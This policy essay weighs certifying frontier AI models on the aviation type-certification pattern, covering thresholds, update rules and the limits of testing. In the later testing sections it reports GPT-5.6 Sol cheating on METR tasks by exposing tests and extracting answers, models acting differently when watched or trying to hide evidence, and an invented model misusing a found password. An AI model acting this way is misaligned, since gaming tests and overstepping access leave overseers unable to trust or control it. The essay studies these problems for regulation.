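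Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks that stem from development. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A developer's duties can therefore apply before release if the model is headed for the European market. They do not clearly apply to a model that a company shelves or keeps for its own use outside Europe. Such a model could still break into a computer in Europe, much as a model under test reached a health database in Australia.

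## Where could a line between experimental and certified AI models be drawn?

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is the fullest proposal for certifying AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. It proposes a form of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. A new Federal AI Administration would have to give approval before a developer trained a large model, again before the final tests, and again before release.

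### From training plan to deployment card

The developer would first report how much computing it plans to use for training. Most models planned for fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would need no further review. The agency could still require a review of a smaller model with an unusual design.

A developer above the threshold applies for a training authorization. It must describe the model and its training data, give a timetable, and show that its safety measures work and that its data centres can resist theft. It must also predict, with a margin of error, how capable the model will be at several points during training. If the developer guesses too high, it spends money on unnecessary precautions, and if it guesses too low, the agency may pause the training. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the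 world a third of the way through training.

Salvador wants approval to come before training because thieves could copy a powerful model before any customer had used it, and because training and early testing may themselves be dangerous. The FAA requires nothing this early, since an airplane needs a certificate only to fly.

Training takes several months, and the agency uses the time to write the certification basis, the list of requirements for that model. Meanwhile, the developer plans an experiment or argument to meet each one. Salvador wants the requirements to be as testable as the FAA's. For example, the FAA requires a twin-engine airliner to have a climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent available once it reaches 400 feet on takeoff. Special conditions would cover new abilities. If a model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to follow the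 files in which site owners list pages that automated visitors should not open.

The developer then runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests without announcing which, and can add private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can alter the model and repeat many of the earlier tests, or ask for approval in a narrower setting where the requirement does not apply.

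A developer that obtains a certificate also receives a model deployment card, which lists the conditions for using the model. Deploying it in any other way is illegal. The certificate needs no regular renewal, but the developer must retest the model periodically, report incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

Salvador has no equivalent of experimental status. The developer may train and test a model, but even its own engineers may not use it for work until a card covers internal deployment. An experimental status would have to address the uses in between, such as a partner trying out an unfinished model or staff using one to write code.

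### What has changed since 2024

In a chapter on implementation, Salvador rates twelve obstacles by depth, like ponds. Three are shallow, four are too "blurry" to judge, and five are deep:

- developers may deploy a model secretly, or swap in a different one after approval;
- nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements;
- tests may not be good enough to show that a model meets them;
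- a fixed compute threshold will become a worse guide to danger as training gets more efficient;
- delays could cost the United States its lead in AI.

Some of the more favourable ratings relied on facts that are no longer true. In 2024, no known model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is at about five times the threshold, though it labels the estimate speculative.

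Salvador also expected each developer to release a new generation every one to two years, which would leave the agency with only a few projects at a time. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI alone released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5. Salvador was probably right that few companies could afford to train the largest models, but those few can still submit many applications.

Secret training was rated a minor problem, partly because Biden's order required the owners of very large data centres to report their location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That rating may still hold, because a training run of this size is still expensive and hard to hide, but a regulator would need a new reporting rule.

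Salvador's figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 is out of date. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Neither aircraft's design was the main problem, so the collision is weak evidence about type certification, but it shows that passenger safety depends on more than approved designs.

### Translating the aviation terms

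Salvador borrows aviation's procedure for certifying a design. To borrow the experimental certificate as well, a lawmaker would have to define the AI equivalents of a passenger and a flight test area.

A customer resembles a passenger in relying on a machine they cannot inspect, but a customer also tells the model what to do and may connect it to other systems. If a hospital uses a model to answer patients' letters, the hospital resembles an airline because it decides how to operate the machine, and the clerk who checks the drafts is somewhat like a pilot. The patients are like passengers, although they are not the model's customers. If another customer uses the same model to break into the hospital's computers, the patients are like people under the flight path. A rule written to protect customers would not address the harm that customers can do to others.

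The crew would be the developer's staff and the testers it hires. The FAA lets a manufacturer carry its own employees on a prototype if they are needed for the flight, and the same condition would be useful here. An engineer who probes an unreleased model for faults is crew, but a thousand programmers at the same company who use it for their daily work are not, because they are not needed for the test. An AI agent working unattended overnight may have no crew in the sense that matters, because nobody is in a position to take over.

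"Hire" is harder to define because free access usually brings a developer some benefit, such as conversations to learn from or a larger share of the market. Counting every benefit as compensation would make nearly every preview for hire, while counting only money would let a developer offer an experimental model to hundreds of millions of people by charging nothing. Internal use raises a different problem, because the developer can sell what the model produces. The FAA told the owner of a home-built airplane that he could sell magnetic survey data because he was carrying nobody else. By that reasoning, a developer could sell software written by an uncertified model, but bad software can do its buyer far more damage than a bad survey.

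For an AI model, the equivalent of a flight test area would be the set of computers, accounts and networks it is allowed to reach. The FAA's conditions for leaving the area carry over fairly well. The developer would have to show that the model keeps to its task, stops when told to, and has no hazardous characteristics. But unlike an airplane, a model may try to get out of its test area, as several did in 2026. Its output can also leave the area while the model stays inside, for example if a tester repeats a dangerous recipe to a friend. The limits therefore have to cover who may see the output as well as what the model may connect to.

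The passenger notice could easily be adapted into an on-screen warning, but this would not reach people who receive emails from the model or customers of a company that has built the model into its own product. The pilot's duty to tell air traffic controllers that an aircraft is experimental may be more useful to copy. An experimental AI agent could be required to identify itself as experimental to every website or computer system it contacts, so that the owner could turn it away.

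An AI model's type should be its weights together with the safeguards, instructions, tools and any second model that people use with them. Every copy of the weights is identical, but a certificate for the weights alone would not cover the whole product. For example, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its index in June, the score was for Fable with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Under this definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would need separate certificates even though they share a model.

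An FAA inspector has to compare each aircraft with its approved design. Checking a copy of a model's weights is much easier, because a computer can compare the file with the approved one. But installations vary. One customer might let the model read a folder, while another lets it make payments. Nobody could inspect every installation, so a regulator could instead approve a standard list of connections and require a separate application for riskier connections.

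### Six places to draw the line

Regulators could use training compute and measured capability to decide which models need a certificate. They could use the other candidates in the table to decide what a developer may do with a model before it is certified.

| Possible line | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer can estimate it before training starts | Efficient models, and abilities that other software adds later |
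| Measured capability | It reflects what the model can do, whatever the training cost | Dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for |
| Number of users | It limits the harm from mistakes repeated across many people | A single malicious user, or a test that reaches outsiders |
| Payment | It identifies most ordinary commercial use | Free products and internal use |
| Access to tools and networks | It limits what the model can do to outsiders directly | Dangerous advice that a person carries out |
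| Publication of weights | It marks the point after which nobody can recall the model | Everything that happens while the developer hosts the model |

Compute is attractive because it is the only one of these measures that is related to danger and available before the model exists, but it is getting less reliable. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next table compares scores on that index with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

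| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 (likely) | 149.7 |

If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 4 but missed two models that scored slightly higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, used about a seventh as much computing as GPT-5 and performed about as well.

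Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, sets a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer above that threshold would be covered only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research and development budget exceeded $1 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro would fall just below this compute threshold too. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

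A capability threshold would be fairer, but the measurements are rough. A threshold of 150 on Epoch's index would include GPT-5 and exclude DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the uncertainty range around each score is nine or ten points wide. A general index is also a poor measure of danger. A regulator would do better to set thresholds for particular abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and to require testing during training so that it learned of these abilities in time to act.

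The number of users matters most for ordinary mistakes. A model that gives bad medical advice once in a thousand answers will hurt more people if a hundred million use it than if a hundred do. The number matters much less for deliberate attacks, since one capable criminal may be enough to carry one out. Payment has a similar weakness as a criterion, and works better as evidence that a developer has moved beyond testing than as the dividing line.

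The line could be drawn at access to tools and networks, which most closely matches how harm reaches people outside the test. A model that can run code on an internet-connected computer can cause harm directly, while one that can only write text to a tester has to persuade or inform somebody first.

Publishing a model's weights deserves the strictest treatment. Anyone who downloads the model can run it the same day, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies or make their owners keep the safeguards on. In aviation, a designer can sell plans for a home-built airplane without a type certificate, but the builder still has to get an airworthiness certificate before flying it.

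The most workable arrangement would probably combine several of these lines. The regulator would use compute to identify which training runs to watch, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models needed a certificate. Until a model was certified, its developer could not publish its weights, sell it to the public or connect it to outside systems without supervision.

### Is safety a property of a model?

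Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that a regulator cannot sensibly certify a model on its own. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that you can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is never shown to the model, so developers could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners and website blocklists.

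They make a similar point about biological weapons. A would-be attacker would mostly need help with general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped him. Disinformation is no easier to prevent, because a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They still want experts to attack models in tests, but as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

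Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement in their 2024 essay that openly available models added little to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws is now dated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch thinks AI was probably finding them. Disclosure usually helps defenders, but an attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. A model's abilities can therefore change the risk a great deal before anyone has chosen a particular use for it.

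*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. Salvador adds that regulating only finished applications would miss models that are stolen before any application exists, and models that a developer uses internally without ever selling an application that a regulator could examine.

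Aviation also combines the two approaches. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on what a frontier model might do in any setting. A type certificate approves an airplane design only for use within certain limits. The airplane's flight manual sets limits on weight and speed and specifies whether the airplane may fly in icing conditions, while the FAA licenses pilots and airlines separately.

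A type certificate also does not guarantee that nobody will misuse the airplane. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used certified Boeing airliners. The United States responded both by changing the design of airliners, with stronger cockpit doors, and by tightening screening at airports.

This is a good but partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. An airplane carries people and things through the air, so a regulator can list most of its uses. A general-purpose model's uses are harder to list, because it may write a poem for one customer and run a payroll for the next. Salvador's deployment settings, such as a public website or internal access, describe how people reach the model more than what they do with it.

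Certifiers could still assess some properties of the model and its safeguards, such as how much it would help a determined attacker and whether it keeps to its task. They could not establish that people will use every email it writes honestly. Hospitals and banks would also need rules for using a certified model, just as airlines need rules for operating a certified airplane.

### Updates and the pace of release

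A certificate for an aircraft design can stay useful for decades, but AI developers replace their models much faster. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

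If certification took six months, a developer that had to wait while its rivals did not could see three or four models take the lead and be overtaken before it released its own. If every developer had to wait, their models would come out later but in much the same order. The delay would most hurt companies competing with a developer outside the regulator's reach, particularly one that gives its weights away.

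The figures slightly overstate the problem, because some changes of leader involve small improvements. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro took the lead in October with 150.5. A regulator could treat most new versions as the FAA treats a derivative airliner, by examining what has changed and what the change affects. It would then need to decide which changes void a certificate.

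Salvador would require a developer that fine-tunes a model (gives it a short extra round of training) before certification to repeat a large share of the tests. After certification, a developer that fine-tunes the model to close a security gap would only need to notify the agency, which may repeat some tests while customers keep using the model. This leniency makes sense for urgent repairs, since a slow approval would leave a known fault in service. But fine-tuning can do harm by accident, even when it is meant as a repair.

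Anthropic proposes a test based on a model's effects. A developer would have to publish a new system card for general access to a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area than its earlier models, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. The proposal requires only a document, but the same test could determine when a model needs fresh approval. It would suit certification better than counting changed lines of code or hours of training, because small changes can matter a great deal, as when a modest extension of existing software made MCAS dangerous on the 737 MAX.

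On that basis, a large new round of training would normally require a new certificate, and weakening a safeguard would void the existing one until the regulator approved the change. A developer could strengthen a safeguard immediately, with tests afterwards. A new tool would need an amendment even if the weights stayed the same, because a model that gains access to email, for example, can reach people it could not reach before. Replacing the fallback model should count as a change too. As in aviation, the regulator would have to add up small changes since the last full review, because a developer could otherwise turn one model into another through a series of small updates.

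The hardest case is a model that becomes more capable even though its developer hasn't changed it. Outsiders can write software, called scaffolding, that calls a model many times and keeps the best result. The certified model is still the same file, but the original tests no longer show what people can do with it. Periodic retesting would catch some of these improvements, and the regulator would then need the power to restrict the certified model, as the FAA can restrict aircraft with an airworthiness directive.

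### An invented model, from test to certificate

The following example is the author's own. The company Northgate, its model Alder and the regulator are invented, and the numbers only illustrate the steps.

Northgate is training Alder to write software. Halfway through, a required test shows that Alder can find unknown flaws in widely used programs, which puts it over the capability threshold. Northgate may finish the training, but it now needs an experimental certificate and will later need two more approvals.

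| | Experimental | Provisional | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research and certification tests | Preparing partners to use the model, and finding faults in service | Any lawful use within the certificate's limits |
| Who may use it | 80 named staff and hired testers | Trained staff at 30 vetted organisations | Any customer who accepts the terms |
| Payment | None | Running costs only | Ordinary prices |
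| Tools and networks | Closed copies of real systems | Partners' own systems, with a person approving each outside action | A list of approved tools, with separate approval for payments and industrial controls |
| Notice | A warning to everyone who sees the output | The same warning, and identification to every outside system | Published limits and known faults |
| Weights | Kept in two approved data centres | Kept in approved data centres | Not published without separate approval |
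| Duration | 12 months, renewable | 6 months, not renewable | No fixed end, with retesting every 6 months |

Northgate asks to let its 3,000 programmers use Alder at once. The regulator refuses, because the certificate covers testing and most of the programmers would be doing ordinary work. In the ninth week, during a test in a simulated company, Alder finds a password in an old file and uses it to open a system outside its task. Northgate suspends the tests, retrains the model and repeats the earlier tests, which takes two months.

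Alder then passes enough tests for provisional status. Thirty organisations that maintain important software begin using it on their own code. One of them also wants Alder to answer its customers' questions. The regulator refuses because the customers are not needed for the work and have not agreed to take part. The FAA keeps ordinary passengers off provisionally certificated airliners for much the same reason.

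Five months later, Northgate receives a certificate for Alder with a particular set of safeguards and tools, and begins selling access to the public. It soon applies to add email, and the regulator approves an amendment after testing how Alder handles messages written to trick it. The regulator rejects Northgate's application to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards the certificate depends on.

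The following spring, a student releases scaffolding that runs Alder forty times on each problem and combines the answers, and Alder's score for finding software flaws jumps. Northgate has done nothing wrong, but the regulator orders it to stop unvetted customers from using Alder to run code until it retests the safeguards. Some of those customers have built products on Alder and lose several weeks of business.

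The most debatable decision is the refusal to let Northgate's three thousand programmers use Alder during the experimental stage. They would have found many faults that the eighty testers missed, and they would have been better placed than the public to recognise them. A more lenient regulator might have allowed them to use it on computers with no outside connection. But the programmers would have been writing code for Northgate's products, so any flaw Alder put into that code could have reached customers months before Alder was certified.

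## Could a frontier model be shown to meet a certification standard?

A real regulator would first have to write the pass marks that Alder's invented regulator already had. It could not yet do this for most of the dangers that worry people about frontier models.

A certifier needs a written requirement, a test of whether the product meets it, and reason to believe that the result will hold in real use. An airliner's wing must withstand a specified load, and engineers can test it by bending it on a rig until it breaks. They can expect the result to hold in flight because decades of measurements show what loads airliners meet, and because a wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

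The table gives the position for three risks in late 2026.

| Risk | Written requirement | Test | Grounds for extending the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Developers' own danger levels, with no agreed pass mark for safeguards | Good for a model's abilities, patchy for its safeguards | Partial, because attackers keep finding new methods |
| Biological misuse | Developers' own danger levels, again with no agreed pass mark | Indirect, through exams, written plans and harmless laboratory work | Weak, because nobody can test the real outcome |
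| Loss of control | No agreed definition | Partial, mainly tests of whether a model keeps to its task | Very weak, because a model may behave differently under test |

### What a clean run of tests proves

As with a fleet of test airplanes, *n* independent trials of a model without a failure can only put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

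A thousand trials without a failure show only that the model fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. A million such trials lower that limit to about three in a million. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the model could still fail about 300,000 times a day in the first case and 300 in the second.

AI developers can run a million short trials much faster than Boeing can fly a million test hours, but a person or another program has to judge every answer. If the judge catches only 60 per cent of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no detected failures rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, a clean run gives no evidence of how common that kind is.

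The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, because a developer can draw its test questions from those that customers ask, but not for deliberate misuse. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a safeguard. A test of a million random prompts would find no such prompt about nine times in ten, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They start with tricks that worked on other models, vary the ones that nearly work, and can use a second model to search for more. An attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent for everyone who copies it.

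The trials may not be independent either. A tester could generate a million hostile prompts from 200 basic ideas. If all the variants of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides evidence closer to that of 200 trials than of a million. The upper bound is then 1.5 per cent, and it applies only to attacks similar to those 200.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target concerns faults and weather, whereas a model's safeguards must also withstand people looking for weak points, so safes are a better comparison. An American testing laboratory rates safes by how long they resist experts with tools, and a safe rated TL-30 has resisted 30 minutes of work. A regulator could write a similar requirement for a model, for instance that five expert teams who know how the safeguards work must each fail to get forbidden help from it in 500 hours of trying. A model could be tested against this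 standard, but the rating would go out of date quickly. A burglar has to open every safe separately, while one working prompt gets past the safeguards on every copy of the model until the developer blocks it. The rating would therefore need an expiry date, and the developer would need to be able to change the safeguards after the model was rated.

### Cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is the easiest of the three to test because it is usually clear whether the model got into the target computer, and testers can build a target with flaws that appear in no training data. OpenAI's "Critical" level is also specific enough that the company could decide GPT-6 Astra had reached it.

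But that level describes how dangerous a model is before anyone adds safeguards, and the developer uses it to decide when to take more care. To certify the public version, a regulator would need a second number that limits how much dangerous help that version may still give. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but what counts as sufficient has to be settled case by case. The regulator could not just demand the lowest possible figure, because many of the same requests come from people repairing their own systems.

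An ability test also shows only the minimum a model can do. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, a cleverer user with better scaffolding might still succeed, as the student did with Alder. Evaluators can allow for this by trying hard to get the most out of a model and by leaving a margin below the danger level, but nobody has established how large the margin should be.

### Biological misuse

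In biology, a model reaches the "High" level of OpenAI's 2025 framework if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. The framework is right in principle to focus on the help a model gives, because what matters is how much further someone gets with the model than with a search engine and a textbook.

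Measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon is much harder, since no one can run a trial in which success means a working weapon. Evaluators instead set exams on laboratory problems or ask volunteers to write plans. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. That large effect is a good reason for caution, but a plan that scores well can still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and on noticing that a culture looks wrong.

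A trial in which novices do real laboratory work with harmless organisms comes closer to measuring the danger, but it would have to be large. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model and 10 per cent succeed with one, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need bench space and supervision for everyone. The work could take months, and newer models would probably have overtaken the one in the trial by then.

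It is also harder to justify extending the result for biological misuse than for cyber misuse, because biological attacks are very rare. Cyberattacks happen often enough that a developer can compare its tests with what criminals are doing. A certifier could go years without learning that its biological test was wrong, until an attack caused an epidemic.

### Loss of control

"Loss of control" can mean anything from an agent that opens the wrong file to AI systems that people can never again restrain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates scenarios by how badly they affect people and how hard they are to interrupt, and groups them into three degrees. A regulator could build on this, but would still have to specify which degree is unacceptable and how improbable it must be.

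Some of the components can be tested. OpenAI's simulation, for example, included tempting targets outside the assigned task, and Astra pursued none of them. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of runs, since none in 100 would still be consistent with a rate of 3 per cent. It depends more on whether the temptations resemble those a model meets in real work.

The attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even a well-known test can give an unstable result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated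 on them. On one task it hid code in its interim answers to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same tools, and its time horizon estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
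|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed under the first scoring rule and failed under the other two. Each scoring rule is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but breaking into the scoring system shows a different and possibly more worrying ability.

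Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. When METR introduced a new version of its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

METR still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be right, but it is expert opinion based partly on the applicant's own data. OpenAI also had to approve the text before METR could publish it, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

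Unlike a wing, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers have repeatedly found that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Similarly, regulators found in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it. But a model may learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to rule that out.

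OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR reasonably found it reassuring that these faults were so easy to see, because a more dangerous tendency would probably have shown up as well. It would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A certifier can't use such a test, because a clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that it has learned to hide its faults.

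METR considers the question "impossible to validate" through ordinary testing before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes looking beyond the model, at the developer's record of internal incidents, at whether training might be suppressing signs of worse behaviour, and at whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. This approach is closer to auditing an airline than to testing an airplane. METR carried out risk assessment exercises in February and March 2026 and again between August and October.

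### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators face a smaller version of the same problem because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft. The regulators' progress is a fair guide to how soon a strict certifier could handle a frontier model.

Conventional aircraft software has to be traceable. If an airplane must warn its pilots when they descend below a certain height with the landing gear up, engineers break that requirement into smaller ones for the height sensor, the gear switch and the alarm, until each line of code serves a stated requirement. An inspector can then trace any line back to the original requirement, or go from the requirement to the test that checks it.

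A neural network that recognises runways in a camera image has no such lines. It may consist of thousands of numbers that a computer adjusted until the answers came out right, and none of them means "runway". The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* accepts that the links between requirements and software "are broken" in such systems. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers cannot work back from a catastrophe to a fault they cannot identify.

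The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, with new methods of proving that a system meets them. Each retrained version would have to go through the safety process again. The FAA treats learning AI as a subject for research, since no one can check every version of a system that changes itself in flight.

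A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing the new methods since 2019. Its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers attached, and only systems that stop learning before they enter service. The draft goes no higher than assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would be "major" at worst, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December.

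That severity limit is only as reliable as the rating it depends on. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so a machine-learning version of the same system could have fallen within the draft's scope.

EASA (2026) asks applicants to state what a system is for, the conditions in which it will work, and what it should not be used for. The evidence then has to cover those conditions, including abnormal ones. A network that spots other aircraft might be approved only for daylight and clear air. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an unsigned essay from June 2026, EASA's latest concept paper describes these declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Inspectors cannot trace an answer to a particular rule, but they can tell whether the system produced it under conditions that the developer tested.

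None of this is settled law. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that those rules leave generative AI, which includes frontier models, for later. EASA (2026) announced that the June concept paper goes further, covering reinforcement learning and advanced automation. According to the unsigned essay, the paper also cautiously opens the way for ready-made language models in less critical functions. The essay quotes the paper as saying that no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

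A frontier model would fail the entry requirements of the SAE draft, since developers train it partly by reinforcement learning. Its declared conditions would be a bigger obstacle, because for a public chatbot they amount to anything a person can type. A developer could declare something narrower, such as repairing code in three programming languages with no internet connection. It would then have a much better chance of producing evidence to match, but its product would be much less valuable.

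Regulators do allow machine learning where mistakes would do little harm. The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024) sets out the first version of a certification framework for air traffic software, which considers only uses with low safety stakes. The FAA's roadmap suggests gaining experience with AI in experimental aircraft, without the proof that an airline would need. EASA's concept paper describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside the existing one and engineers record its answers without acting on them. An AI developer could run an experimental model this way in a hospital or a bank to learn how it handles real cases while nobody depends on it.

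Engineers can also put a simple, provable system in charge of a complicated one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, calls this run-time assurance and includes it among the methods it assessed. If a learned autopilot goes outside set limits of speed or bank angle, conventional software takes over. The method works well when safety depends on a few quantities that a simple program can check. Such a program can similarly block an AI agent from opening a network connection. It cannot as easily check whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous, and developers mostly use a second AI model for that, which is also hard to certify.

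### Is approval premature?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and author of a major history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They argue that copying US drug approval without changes would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose, but people can retrain a model or build it into something else.
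- The harms are deeply uncertain. The FDA can count patients who recover and patients who die, while no one has a full list of what a frontier model might do, let alone the odds.
- The risks can spread to people who never used the product.
- Several parties share the work, including the original developer, companies that adapt the model and those that sell it on.

Aviation has partial answers to most of these, such as its separate certificates for the design, the factory and the airline. But it has no answer to deep uncertainty. The FAA's arithmetic for catastrophic failures started from a long record of accidents, and no comparable record exists for frontier models. *Certified Safe* is more hopeful about approval, but urges officials and researchers to start specifying requirements and improving tests well before any approval law takes effect.

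Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and think that governments could learn from milder kinds of regulation while testing improves. Supporters of early approval reply that a regulator can start with a weak standard and tighten it, and the FDA's history supports them. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell, and the antifreeze ingredient in it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA just 60 days to object. It added trials of effectiveness in 1962. If Congress had waited until it knew how to design a modern clinical trial, the FDA would have gone another generation without the power to refuse a drug.

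The same history shows the weakness of the reply, because both improvements followed disasters, the second being the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Inspectors could at least travel the country collecting the remaining bottles, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A weak standard is therefore a reasonable start only for a model that its developer can withdraw. A weak standard can also mislead customers, who may take any certificate as proof of safety.

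A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator can use one to approve a system without having a complete list of tests. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to make the whole argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

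Northgate's main claim might be that selling Alder to the public will not materially increase serious cyberattacks. It could support this by showing that Alder lacks an ability such attacks require, that its safeguards withstand experts for a stated number of hours, or that monitoring would catch an attacker before he finished. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts such arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first kind was the easiest to defend while models were weak. Astra's cyber rating means developers can largely no longer use it for cyberattacks, which leaves them to argue from controls, or from trustworthiness, which their tests cannot yet establish.

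A safety case has an advantage over a checklist because the company must write down its assumptions. A safety case for MCAS would have had to include the claim that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

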